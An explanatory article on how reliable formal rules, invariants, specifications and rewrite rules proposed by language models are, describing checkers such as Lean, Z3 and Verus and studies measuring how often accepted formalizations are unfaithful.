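# The reliability of formal rules proposed by language models

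## What a checker checks and what it takes on trust

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language, such as symbolic logic, in which a computer can test reasoning. The term dates from 2018 and comes from mathematics, where researchers wanted to turn informal statements and proofs into code that a machine could check. Large language models have since made the translation much easier, and it is now also used for logic puzzles, planning problems, program requirements and company policies. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues surveyed 81 papers and found several research communities working on it largely in parallel, many without using the term.

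A language model translates loosely worded text into a formal language, and the result is called a formalization. A second program, the checker, then tests whether a formal claim follows from what it is given. Checkers do this very reliably, but if the language model supplies a wrong rule, the checker can correctly derive a wrong answer from it.

### From text to verdict

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, which starts with a few English premises and a conclusion. The model names the things and properties involved, writes the premises as axioms (formal statements that the checker accepts without proof) and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove either the theorem or its negation. The verdict is True if the model proves the theorem, False if it proves the negation, and Uncertain if it can prove neither.

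So a language model may write four different things. A small example from Mensfelt and colleagues contains all four: if all squares have four sides, and all four-sided things are shapes, are all squares shapes?

- The vocabulary: the predicates and definitions. Here it is Square(x), FourSided(x) and Shape(x).
- The rules or axioms. Here there are two, "if x is a square, x has four sides" and "if x has four sides, x is a shape".
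- The claim to be proved: "if x is a square, x is a shape".
- The steps or transformations that lead to the claim. Here they consist of chaining the two rules together.

A checker tests the steps against the vocabulary, the rules and the claim. It does not test whether those three match the English text, so they are its trusted input. In many pipelines the checker also finds the steps itself, so everything the model writes is trusted input.

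Whether a checker tests a formal statement depends more on where the statement sits in the pipeline than on what kind of statement it is. The checker tests a proposed rule if the pipeline passes it as a claim to prove, but uses the same rule without testing it if the pipeline passes it as an axiom.

### SMT solvers and Lean

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Microsoft's Z3 or cvc5, decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The formulas may involve arithmetic and other theories with a fixed meaning. The user declares symbols and asserts formulas about them. The solver returns "sat", and can give values that make every formula true, or "unsat" if no such values exist. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) starts with a puzzle in which Alice in 10 years will be twice as old as Bob is now, and Bob in 22 years will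 be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver returns 18 for Alice and 14 for Bob. To prove that a conclusion follows from some assumptions, the user asserts the assumptions together with the negation of the conclusion. If the solver returns "unsat", the conclusion cannot be false while the assumptions are true.

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Most of Lean exists to help people and programs find proofs. Errors in that part do little harm, because a small core program called the kernel accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid. Bugs in the kernel are rare but do occur, according to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative effort in Lean. Even without bugs, the kernel will accept a validly proved theorem that assumes more than its source does, as *Statistical Theory in the Age of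 Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. One lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes any added axioms and any gaps left in the proof. The strictest uses a tool called comparator, which rebuilds a suspect proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the exact statement in a file the user wrote beforehand. The manual recommends this check for high-risk cases and classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. All of these checks are meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended one.

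### Only members may vote

Suppose a club has the bylaw "Only members may vote", and Ann is a member. May Ann vote?

The vocabulary is simple: Member(x), MayVote(x) and the name Ann. The correct rule is

∀x (MayVote(x) → Member(x)),

or "anyone who may vote is a member". A language model might instead write

∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x)),

or "every member may vote". The word "only" reverses the direction of the implication, and Axiom Academy's *Translation Examples* warns students about exactly this. The mistake is much older than language models. Kim and colleagues include the reversed implication in their table of errors and trace it to work by Barker-Plummer and colleagues in 2008, who analyzed 604,000 wrong translations by students.

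The solver receives the reversed rule, the fact Member(Ann), and the negated conclusion, that Ann may not vote. It returns "unsat", so the pipeline reports that it has proved that Ann may vote. A Lean proof would need only one step, applying the rule to Ann, and the kernel would accept it. Both checks are correct in that the conclusion does follow from the reversed rule.

With the correct rule, the solver returns "sat" because it finds a possible situation in which Ann is a member but may not vote, perhaps because the club makes new members wait a year. The bylaw doesn't settle whether Ann may vote, so the right verdict is Uncertain. The correct rule also implies that Carl, who is not a member, may not vote. Nothing about Carl follows from the reversed rule, so a formalization that uses it leaves out the one thing the bylaw forbids, which is voting by non-members.

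### Sound and faithful

A rule is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A formalization is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the text it translates. A rule can have either property without the other. For example, "every member may vote" is an unfaithful translation of the bylaw "only members may vote", but it is sound in a club where every member does have a vote. In a club that ignores the bylaw and lets guests vote, the correct translation is faithful but unsound, because it leads from "this guest may vote" to "this guest is a member". A valid proof guarantees neither property, since validity concerns only the steps of the proof.

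Mathematics has the same split. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which tacitly assumes that the set is not empty, and gives three Lean versions, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed. One is faithful. Another omits that assumption, which makes the statement false. The third changes "there is a point x such that for every y" to "for every y there is a point x", which makes it trivially true, because x can be y itself. Asking for a proof would eventually expose the false version, since nobody can prove it, but not the trivial version, which has a one-line proof.

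A formal statement can look right word for word but be wrong because of how its terms are defined. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), a model translated the statement that a nonempty set of real square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks the same, but Mathlib, the standard Lean library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points for faithfulness.

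Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that even a better checker could not test whether a formal statement is faithful to an informal question. They credit the argument to James Fetzer's 1988 work on program verification. A program can compare the statement with the question only if the question is also in formal form. Someone must then judge whether that form is faithful, which is the original problem again, and the regress stops only when a person decides that some formula means what the question means. Mensfelt and colleagues also think full automation is impossible in principle. They therefore separate equivalence of meaning, which is the goal, from a "validation criterion", a test that a computer can run and that approximates that goal. The argument rules out a mechanical certificate of faithfulness but still allows mechanical tests that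 catch errors.

### How many accepted results are wrong

For anyone relying on such a system, the useful number is the share of accepted results that are wrong:

share wrong = (unfaithful and accepted) / (all accepted)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 formalizations, of which 100 are unfaithful. All 900 faithful ones run, but 60 of the unfaithful ones fail to run because of an error the checker can detect. The checker then accepts 940 formalizations, and 40 of them (about 4.3%) are wrong even though the checker made no mistakes. Checking lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.3%, but only because most of the unfaithful formalizations also had errors the checker could detect. If only 10 of the 100 had failed to run, the error rate would be 90/990, or about 9.1%.

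Zhang and colleagues had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, with tools for drafting, searching and trying out code. Lean accepts a statement here if it compiles, with no proof required. Of the 227 translations, 198 compiled, and a majority of human reviewers confirmed that 54 of those (27%) were unfaithful to the originals. The reviewers looked only at outputs that two language-model judges had already rejected. In a separate sample of 70 outputs that both judges had passed, an expert found 3 more errors, so the true figure is probably nearer 30%.

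The same experiment shows how the filter can weaken. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them (17%). When the model could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76 (37%). The feedback still helped, because the number of statements the judges passed rose from 45 to 127. But a model that revises until its code compiles first removes the errors Lean can detect, and those errors had been keeping out many unfaithful statements.

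Newer models do much better on these statements. A review by two language models found translation errors in only 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling outputs and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Both figures are lower bounds, because the review covered only outputs that a judge had rejected. The models may also have seen the source textbooks in training, since these are public.

### What can expose an error in trusted input

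One easy test is to look for a contradiction. Suppose the club also bars anyone under 18 from voting, and Ann is 17. The reversed rule implies that she may vote and the age rule implies that she may not, so a solver given only the rules and facts returns "unsat". The correct rule creates no conflict. The pipeline has to run this test explicitly, because every statement follows from a contradiction. A pipeline that skips it will report "Ann may vote" as proved, and will also report "Ann may not vote" as proved if that statement is checked.

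Benchmarks come with answer keys, and a verdict that contradicts the key also suggests a mistake in the translation. A right verdict is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, as Mensfelt and colleagues note, because a bad rule may play no part in the proof or may lead to the right answer by luck.

Another way to check a translation is to translate the sentence a second time and compare the results, as Amazon's service for turning company policies into rules does. If the two formalizations are not logically equivalent, at least one is unfaithful. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are faithful, because different language models tend to make the same errors. Two models might both misread "only" in the same way, for example.

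Test cases work well where the possibilities are few. Mensfelt and colleagues describe a formalized game in which two people each choose between opera and football. The test checks the payoffs for every combination of choices against the correct ones. For the bylaw, one question about a member whose voting rights are suspended would be enough. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) builds fuzz testing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs, into the translation itself. Similarly, *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) notes that people gain confidence in a library's definitions by proving that they have the expected properties.

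The remaining check is for a person to read the formal statements, which can be much shorter than the proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs, and Kallel and El Louadi counted 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of files containing the statements. But those statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each one with the standard notion. This requires a specialist who also reads Lean, and specialists disagree. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of the cases.

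A language model can stand in for the human reader, but as translations improve, a larger share of its rejections are mistaken. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of faithful outputs and misses 10% of unfaithful ones. When 30% of the outputs are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but when only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%.

Three questions therefore apply to each of the eight cases that follow: what the model wrote, how often it was wrong, and which errors the later stages caught. What the model wrote limits what the checker can contribute. If the model proposes a fact about a program loop, the checker can test the whole proposal, but if it writes the definitions and the theorem, those determine what the checker tests.

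## Loop invariants and program specifications

A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that is true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Verifiers need invariants because a loop may run any number of times, and no tool can try every case. With an invariant, three checks cover all the runs. Finding a suitable invariant is hard because no algorithm can do it for every program, and writing one by hand is slow and error-prone.

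The checks relate the invariant to a precondition, which states what holds before the loop, and a postcondition, which states what must hold after it. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, call them initiation, preservation and exit:

- Initiation: the precondition implies the invariant.
- Preservation: if the invariant and the loop condition are both true, the invariant is still true after one more pass.
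- Exit: if the invariant is true and the loop condition is false, the postcondition is true.

If an invariant passes all three checks, then by induction the postcondition holds whenever the loop ends. Showing that the loop ends requires a separate proof.

### Three candidates for one loop

A simple program sets x to 0, then runs a loop that adds 1 to x while x is below n, where n is a non-negative integer. The goal is to prove that x = n when the loop ends.

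| Candidate | Initiation | Preservation | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x < n | fails for n = 0 | fails for x = 0, n = 1 | passes |
| x ≥ 0 | passes | passes | fails for x = 1, n = 0 |
| x ≤ n | passes | passes | passes |

The first candidate fails when n is 0, because the loop then starts with x = 0, and 0 is not below 0. It is a tempting guess because it is the loop condition itself. It passes the exit check only because x cannot be both below n and not below n, and a contradiction implies anything.

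The invariant "x is at least 0" is true throughout the loop but too weak. When the loop exits, the verifier can derive only that x is at least 0 and at least n, which does not rule out x = 1 when n = 0.

The invariant "x is at most n" works. It holds at the start because n is at least 0. If x is below n, adding 1 brings it to at most n, since both are whole numbers. When the loop exits, x is at most n and not below n, so x = n.

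Any statement that passes the three checks can serve as the invariant, however the model arrived at it, because an invariant doesn't translate anything it would have to be faithful to. The trusted input is the program, the precondition and the postcondition, all of which the benchmark supplies in the systems described next.

### Proposal, counterexample, repair

In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) paired three OpenAI reasoning models with the solver Z3. Their system takes a C program with a known precondition and postcondition, and prepares a solver file with a gap where the invariant belongs. The model reads the program and the file and fills the gap. Z3 then searches for values that break one of the three checks. If there are none, the system accepts the invariant. Otherwise it sends the values back to the model, along with the earlier proposals and an instruction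 to rule the values out. It returns syntax errors in the same way, and stops after five failed proposals.

For the small loop above, Z3 might reject the proposal "x is at least 0" with the counterexample x = 1 and n = 0. No run of the loop reaches that state, but in the exit check the invariant is Z3's only information about which values the loop reaches. The counterexample therefore shows the model a state that its invariant must still exclude.

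For one benchmark program, a model proposed sn = i − 1 as the loop invariant. Z3 returned the counterexample i = 0, size = −2 and sn = −1, which satisfies the proposal and the exit condition but violates the postcondition. The model then added the bounds i ≥ 1 and i ≤ size + 1, and according to the paper, Z3 accepted the result. These bounds imply that size is at least 0, so the new version can pass the initiation check only if the precondition rules out a negative size.

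The code that calls the solver must also encode the checks correctly, and Z3 cannot verify that code. The paper's listing asserts the negations of all three checks and then calls Z3 once. Run as written, this would search for a single state that breaks all three checks at once, and "x is at least 0" would pass because it breaks only one. The paper's text and example describe three separate checks, so the listing is probably abbreviated.

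OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini each solved all 133 programs in Code2Inv, a benchmark of C programs with one loop each. The best earlier system, which used GPT-4, had solved 107. o1 got every invariant right on its first proposal. o1-mini needed a second proposal for 5 programs. o3-mini's first proposal failed on 38 programs (29%), but it never needed more than four proposals. Average times ranged from 14.5 seconds per program for o1-mini to 55.5 seconds for o1.

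So wrong proposals lead only to extra attempts. The benchmark dates from 2018, and the models may have seen solutions to it in training. That would make the result weaker evidence of skill, but a remembered invariant has to pass the same checks as a new one.

### Feedback on the model's own reasoning

A counterexample gives values that break an invariant but doesn't identify the mistake that led the model to propose that invariant. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a tool that looks for the mistake in the model's reasoning.

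Their first example is a loop where a counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass either adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1 from it. The goal is to prove that a ends up between −m and m. GPT-4o proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, that j is at least 1, and that m is positive. All of this is true, but the invariant sets no upper limit on j, so the exit check fails.

LORIS now prompts the model to prove the failed check in numbered steps of ordinary language. A separate session of a language model translates each step into implications, and Z3 tests them one at a time. In the example, the model reasoned that j is greater than m at the end and therefore equals m + 1. Z3 rejects "if j > m, then j = m + 1", because j could also be m + 2. LORIS reports the faulty step and the reason, and the model adds the missing limit, j ≤ m + 1.

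The model did worse with vaguer feedback. When the researchers told it only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the statement about a with the goal. That version fails the preservation check because a can equal m and then rise to m + 1.

Li and colleagues tested LORIS on 460 C programs with one loop each, running every program five times. With GPT-4.1, the tool solved 445 programs at least once and succeeded in 93.1% of the runs. Two earlier tools that send back counterexamples solved 414 and 409 programs with the same model, and each succeeded in about 85% of the runs. LORIS used longer prompts, with about 8,300 input tokens per success compared with 4,500 and 2,300 for the earlier tools.

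These programs were harder for the models than Code2Inv had been for o1. GPT-4.1's first proposal passed in 1,259 of the 2,300 runs, so it was wrong or insufficient about 45% of the time. Another 882 runs succeeded after feedback, and the remaining 159 never did. In some failures, the model misread the whole program, which feedback on single steps did little to correct. In one, it kept adjusting its invariants to allow for a negative y, although the branch that would make y negative could never run.

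### Why a mistranslation only costs time

Translating reasoning steps is itself autoformalization, and it often goes wrong. Li and colleagues inspected 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 of them (83%) correct. Sometimes the model turned an update such as "x becomes x + 1" into the equation x = x + 1, which is false for every number, and sometimes it left out a limit that the text had established earlier.

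A bad translation can make LORIS flag a correct step as wrong or miss a faulty one. Either way, the model gets poor advice and may need more attempts or run out of time. But a bad translation can't get a wrong invariant accepted, because LORIS uses the translated steps only to write the next prompt. A separate verifier, Frama-C, makes the final decision from the C program, the proposed invariants and the goal. In the club example, by contrast, the mistranslated bylaw went to the solver as an axiom, and nothing tested it.

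A strict final check also makes training data easy to produce. King and Koutavas took verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and damaged their invariants in 26 ways, such as adding the loop condition as an invariant. They kept a damaged version only if Dafny rejected it, and trained small models to repair it from the error message. Training on these repairs and on examples with the invariant missing raised the share of 472 test programs that Gemma-4-E4B could verify from 8.1% to 50.8%. Dafny rejects the trained model's attempts on the rest.

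### When the model also writes the goal

Now suppose a model also writes the specification, and it writes "x is at least 0" instead of "x = n". The invariant "x is at least 0" was too weak for the original goal, but it passes all three checks for this one, and the verifier reports success. The proof is valid, but it is almost no evidence that the loop counts to n, because a program that sets x to 7 and ignores n would also pass.

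*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example from Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated specification requires the result to have the minimum length but does not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it allows the answer [9]. The function itself was correct, and the proof succeeded.

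A specification can also be too strong, meaning that it requires something a correct program doesn't do. "x = n and x is even" is too strong for the loop above. Verifiers expose many of these errors, because a correct program cannot meet the specification and the proof fails. If the specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and the verifier gives no warning.

Narrowing a precondition, by contrast, weakens the whole specification. The precondition "n is at least 1" excludes n = 0, so the proof no longer covers that case. An impossible precondition, such as "n is below 0 and above 0", covers no inputs, so any program satisfies any postcondition.

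Papers use the terms soundness and completeness for these two properties but differ on which is which. In the VERINA benchmark, described below, a sound specification accepts only correct programs, whereas in *SpecRL* (2026) it allows everything the program does. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" are clearer.

### VERINA: testing specifications on examples

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) assembled *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, and scored code, specifications and proofs separately. Each task has a description in English, a reference program, a reference specification and a set of tests. The typical task has 5 positive tests, which are correct input-output pairs, and 12 negative tests, which contain either an invalid input or a wrong output.

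To score a postcondition, the benchmark compares it with the reference on all valid inputs. If P is the reference precondition, Q the reference postcondition and Q′ the model's version, there are two questions:

- Does P ∧ Q′ imply Q? If not, Q′ accepts a wrong output and is too weak.
- Does P ∧ Q imply Q′? If not, Q′ rejects a correct output and is too strong.

In the small loop, "x is at least 0" fails the first test because it accepts x = 7 for n = 3. The condition "x = n and x is even" fails the second test because it rejects x = 3 for n = 3.

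One task is to remove the element at position k from an array. Positions start at 0, so the correct precondition is that k is less than the array's size. For an array of five elements, a positive test with k = 4 shows that the precondition "k is less than the size minus 1" is wrong, because it excludes the last element. A negative test with k = 5 shows that "k is less than the size plus 1" is also wrong, because it admits a position that doesn't exist.

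The evaluator first asks a language model to prove each implication for all values. If that fails, it substitutes the test values into the formulas and uses Lean to decide each case, with randomly generated values for any remaining variables. A counterexample disproves the implication, but passing every test means only that it might hold. Some cases end as "unknown", and the benchmark reports these as error bars.

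The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, correct specifications for 52.3% and successful proofs for 4.9%, with one attempt at each. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) reported 86.6% on the specification task with Claude Opus 4.5. Its system splits the description into single requirements and generates tests for each, so a failed test shows which requirement to repair. For example, a draft specification for "find the most frequent element" accepted 2 as the answer for the list [1, 2], and the failed test pointed to the rule for ties. The system gets the right outputs for its tests by running a reference program. A user who starts from a description alone would have to write or generate that program first.

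A higher score can also come from wording that is easier for Lean to evaluate. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), a study of whether clarifying questions help, a model specified a way of compressing repeated characters. The first specification passed 2 of the 5 checks of whether it was too strong, and the other 3 ended as "unknown". The second passed all 5, but no check had shown the first to be wrong. In another task, however, which was to compute an exact integer average, a test found a wrong answer that the first specification accepted and the second excluded.

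### CLEVER: proving equivalence with a reference

Tests cover only some possible inputs. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for 161 problems, also in Lean. The model writes a specification from the English description, then must prove it equivalent to a human-written one that it did not see while writing. Next it must write a program and prove that it meets the human-written specification, so a weak specification of its own cannot make this proof easier. In the original experiments, no system completed more than 1 of the 161 problems, and none proved more than 3 specifications equivalent.

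*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer agents, which completed up to 59 problems by the same criterion, though with better tools and without the original ten-minute limit. The paper also found that the reference specifications were arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 problems. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

More than half of the faulty references had mistakes in the Lean code. The most common mistake, which affected 15 problems, was using "and" instead of "if … then". For example, "if the list is not empty, then the result is its largest element" allows any result for an empty list. With "and", this becomes "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element", which is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it.

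The proof stage exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For most of the rest, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. This happened on 34 problems with Claude Opus 4.6, 33 with GPT-5.4 and 24 with Kimi K2.5. It happened more often when the error made the specification weaker.

The equivalence test has gaps too. CLEVER's theorem counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. The test also rejects good specifications. For 13 problems, the English description allowed another sensible reading and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference. Over three rounds of prompting, Claude wrote a specification that counted as a valid reading for 159 of the 161 problems, but it proved only 67 equivalent to the reference. The figure of 159 is less certain because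 it rests on the agent's own judgment, which the researchers inspected.

### How many verified specifications hold up

Wang and colleagues applied several tests to the same specifications, which shows how much each one misses. They used five language models and four ways of generating specifications to produce 13,716 files for 762 tasks in Verus. Each file contained a program, a specification and a proof. For the files that Verus accepted, they ran three further checks:

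- Is the specification empty, with a precondition that is always false or a postcondition that is always true?
- Does it accept the correct cases and reject the wrong ones in a set of tests?
- Can Verus prove it equivalent to a reference specification?

Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. The other 57.7% are not necessarily wrong, since a failed equivalence proof may only mean that the proof was too hard. The tests alone rejected 23.6%, which is firmer evidence because it is based on concrete cases. But tests also miss errors, and Verus could prove only 63.2% of the files that passed them equivalent to the reference. The first check is the narrowest. It would not flag the postcondition "x is at least 0" where x can be negative, because that postcondition excludes some values.

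Verifiers let weak specifications through, but the comparison mostly flagged accepted specifications for seeming to demand too much. In 84.1% of the accepted files it flagged, Verus had failed to prove that the generated specification demanded no more than the reference. In some of these, Verus probably just missed a valid proof. In others, the reference itself was too weak. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them probably defective. When they added a missing guarantee to one of these, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the corrected version.

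## Rewrite rules for compilers and algebra

A rewrite rule lets a program replace one expression with another of equal value. For example, the rule "a × 2 → a << 1", where a stands for any expression, replaces multiplication by two with a shift of the binary digits one place to the left, which is usually faster for a processor. Compilers use large collections of such rules to speed up code, and algebra systems use them to simplify formulas.

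A rewrite rule is a claim that two expressions are equal for all values of their variables. Like a loop invariant, it doesn't translate anything. In many domains, a solver can test the whole claim by searching for values that make the expressions differ, and then the only input that has to be trusted is the description of what the operators mean. But an unsound rule that the test misses can do a lot of harm, because a program may apply it anywhere it fits.

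### E-graphs and equality saturation

When a program applies rules one at a time, the result can depend on the order. For example, the rules "a × 2 → a << 1" and "(a × 2) / 2 → a" can both be applied to the expression (a × 2) / 2. If the program applies the shift rule first, it gets (a << 1) / 2. The second rule no longer matches, so the program misses the simplification to a.

Equality saturation avoids this by keeping all the versions. It stores them in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes. It works as follows:

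1. Put the starting expression and its parts into an e-graph.
2. Find every expression in the e-graph that matches the left side of a rule.
3. For each match, add the right side and merge its class with the class of the matched expression. The old expression stays.
4. Repeat until the rules add nothing new or the program reaches a limit on time or size.
5. From the class of the starting expression, pick the cheapest version according to a cost function.

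In the example, a × 2 and a << 1 end up in the same class, so the second rule still matches and (a × 2) / 2 joins the class of a.

An e-graph can hold a huge number of expressions because the expressions share parts. If one class contains ten versions of x and another contains ten versions of y, a single "+" that joins the two classes represents a hundred sums. Even so, most runs are still producing new expressions when they reach their limit.

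### How one bad rule makes everything equal

Two familiar rules for division are enough to ruin an e-graph:

- a/a → 1
- 0/a → 0

Both are correct unless a is 0. If the term 0/0 gets into the e-graph, the first rule merges its class with the class of 1, and the second rule merges it with the class of 0. The e-graph then treats 1 and 0 as equal. This makes every term x equal to 0, because x = x × 1 = x × 0 = 0, so an optimizer could replace the whole program with 0.

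Rewrite rules can introduce 0/0 into a program that didn't contain it. Herbie, a tool that reduces rounding errors in numerical code, has a rule that rewrites a + b as (a² − b²)/(a − b). The rule is useful for some calculations but wrong when a equals b. It turns x + x into (x² − x²)/(x − x), which ordinary arithmetic rules turn into 0/0.

Experts wrote that rule by hand, and Herbie runs extra checks to detect bad merges and recover from them. In *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, Pal, Saiki and colleagues (2026) generated rules for Herbie automatically. Herbie produced more accurate code with its own rules than with the generated ones, partly because some of Herbie's are unsound.

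A safer version of the first rule adds a guard, rewriting a/a to "if a is not 0 then 1, else a/a". For 0/0 this returns 0/0, so the rule doesn't merge 0/0 with 1.

### Three models propose rules

Pal and colleagues developed Enumo, a language for writing programs that search for rewrite rules. A typical search generates many expressions and evaluates them on sample inputs. If two expressions give the same results on every sample, they form a candidate rule. A verifier then tests the candidates, and a last step drops rules that the others imply.

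The researchers also tried using language models to propose candidate rules. They queried Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 twice each and pooled the answers. The prompt explained the task, listed the allowed values and operators, and gave some example rules. It also named kinds of rules to cover, such as commutativity or the double-angle identities, and required every rule to be sound wherever both sides are defined. In a second round, the researchers showed the models the surviving rules and asked them to find missing ones.

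The first of the three domains was based on Halide, a language for image processing whose compiler uses hand-written rules for integer arithmetic, comparisons and Boolean logic. The other two were trigonometry and exponentials (including logarithms, powers and roots). For these two, the comparison was Herbie's hand-written rules.

In the Halide domain, the models proposed 977 rules, and an SMT solver found 36 of them (3.7%) unsound. The prompt for this domain didn't include division, so these errors did not come from dividing by zero. Rules without division can also look right but fail in special cases. For example, min(a, b) × c → min(a × c, b × c) holds if c is positive, but with a = 1, b = 2 and c = −1, the left side is −1 and the right side is −2.

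A single bad rule can invalidate every equality in the e-graph, so an error rate of 3.7% matters here, though it would be low for many uses. The solver removed all 36 bad rules before any could be used.

### Checking rules that no solver can decide

This test isn't available for trigonometry and exponentials, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two such expressions are always equal. Pal and colleagues used a substitute called derivability. They started from a set of trusted rules and kept a proposed rule only if equality saturation with those rules put its two sides in the same equivalence class.

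Some of the trusted rules for trigonometry define sine, cosine and tangent through the complex exponential, cis(a) = e^(ia). The cosine, for example, is

cos(a) = (cis(a) + cis(−a)) / 2.

Suppose a model proposes cos(−a) → cos(a). By definition, the left side equals (cis(−a) + cis(a)) / 2, since −(−a) is a. Swapping the two terms gives the definition of cos(a), so the rule passes.

If the trusted rules are sound, so is everything derived from them. But the test also rejects some sound rules, either because the derivation is too long for the limits or because it needs a rule outside the trusted set. The researchers left out 13 arithmetic rules for division that fail at zero. Deriving tan(a) × cos(a) → sin(a), however, requires cancelling the cosine against the tangent's denominator, which is valid only where the cosine is not zero.

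The trusted rules can also have unstated conditions. For example, one trusted rule for exponentials, e^(log x) = x, holds over the real numbers only if x is positive. The derivability test does not check this condition.

### Models against search

Pal and colleagues compared rulesets by measuring how many of the hand-written rules each could derive. For each hand-written rule, they placed both sides in an e-graph, applied the ruleset, and checked whether the two sides merged within the limits.

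| Domain | Hand-written rules | Derived by Enumo's search | Derived by the models' first-round rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halide | 725 | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Exponentials | 82 | 43.9% | 52.4% |
| Trigonometry | 45 | 35.6% | 13.3% |

The second round raised the models' result for Halide to 94.3%. In trigonometry, the models' rules derived 6 of Herbie's 45 rules, compared with 16 for the search.

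The derivability test may explain part of that gap. The search could use the 13 division rules because its designers had kept undefined terms such as tan(π/2) out of the e-graph. The test of the models' proposals could not use those rules, so it probably rejected some sound rules about tangents. The search also had more human help in trigonometry, where the researchers designed its seven stages around known families of identities. No sound ruleset could reach 100% in this domain, since some of Herbie's rules are unsound.

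The models' lead in the Halide domain also calls for some caution, because Halide's rules are public and the models may have seen them in training. In addition, the 725 rules exclude all rules with side conditions, which Enumo could not read. Pal and colleagues present the experiment as a test of how easily models fit into their system and do not claim that models beat search in general.

The models and the search found different rules. In the Halide domain, the models' first-round rules could derive 65.0% of the search's rules, and the search's rules could derive 74.5% of the models', so the combined set is stronger than either alone.

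### Asking for terms instead of rules

A model can also supply only the expressions and let Enumo find which are equal. An expression isn't a claim, so a bad one can be useless but not unsound.

Pal and colleagues asked each model for at least 1,000 Halide expressions, in clusters likely to contain equal expressions. After removing duplicates and invalid expressions, they had 5,878. Enumo evaluated these on sample inputs, paired those that gave the same results, and verified and reduced the resulting candidate rules as usual.

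This approach worked badly on its own. Enumo took about an hour and a half to process nearly 200,000 candidates, and the resulting 2,181 rules derived only 28.1% of Halide's rules. After two rounds, the models had directly proposed 370 rules, which derived 94.3%.

The models' expressions were more useful when added to an ordinary search. Enumo first found 480 rules by trying all expressions with up to five symbols, which took 16 seconds. These alone derived 45.1% of Halide's rules. Enumo then used its 480 rules to recognize most of the equalities among the models' expressions as already known, which left only 7,195 candidates. It found 369 more rules in under a minute, and the combined set derived 69.7% of Halide's rules.

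Adding 200 rules found from the expressions to the models' own 370 slightly reduced the share of Halide's rules that the set could derive, from 94.3% to 93.1%. Extra rules can in principle only make more equalities provable, but they also fill the e-graph faster, so a run can reach its limit before it finds the right merge.

### Letting the model choose checkpoints

*Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (Peng, Ji and Xiong, 2025) presents LGuess, a system that starts from a fixed set of rules. It uses a language model only to choose promising intermediate results, called checkpoints, and not to write rules. Equality saturation finds the rewrites between checkpoints.

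One example is to simplify (x + y)² in a number system where a + a = 0 for every a. Multiplying out gives x² + xy + yx + y². The two middle terms cancel, which leaves x² + y². GPT-4o gave the right answer but could not write a valid chain of rewrites leading to it. With the rules provided, the chain has 13 steps, many of which only swap or regroup terms. The model tends to skip such steps.

LGuess begins each phase with a short run of equality saturation, which produces an e-graph of expressions equal to the current one. It then picks one of them at random and prompts GPT-4o to choose whether that expression or the best one so far is closer to the goal. LGuess uses the answer to update a small table of probabilities, such as how often x should appear as the first term of a sum. The table makes similar expressions more likely to be picked next. After a fixed number of comparisons, the best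 expression becomes the checkpoint from which the next phase starts.

In the example, LGuess went through these checkpoints:

- (x + y) · (x + y)
- (x·x + y·x) + (x·y + y·y)
- (x·x + 0) + y·y
- x² + y²

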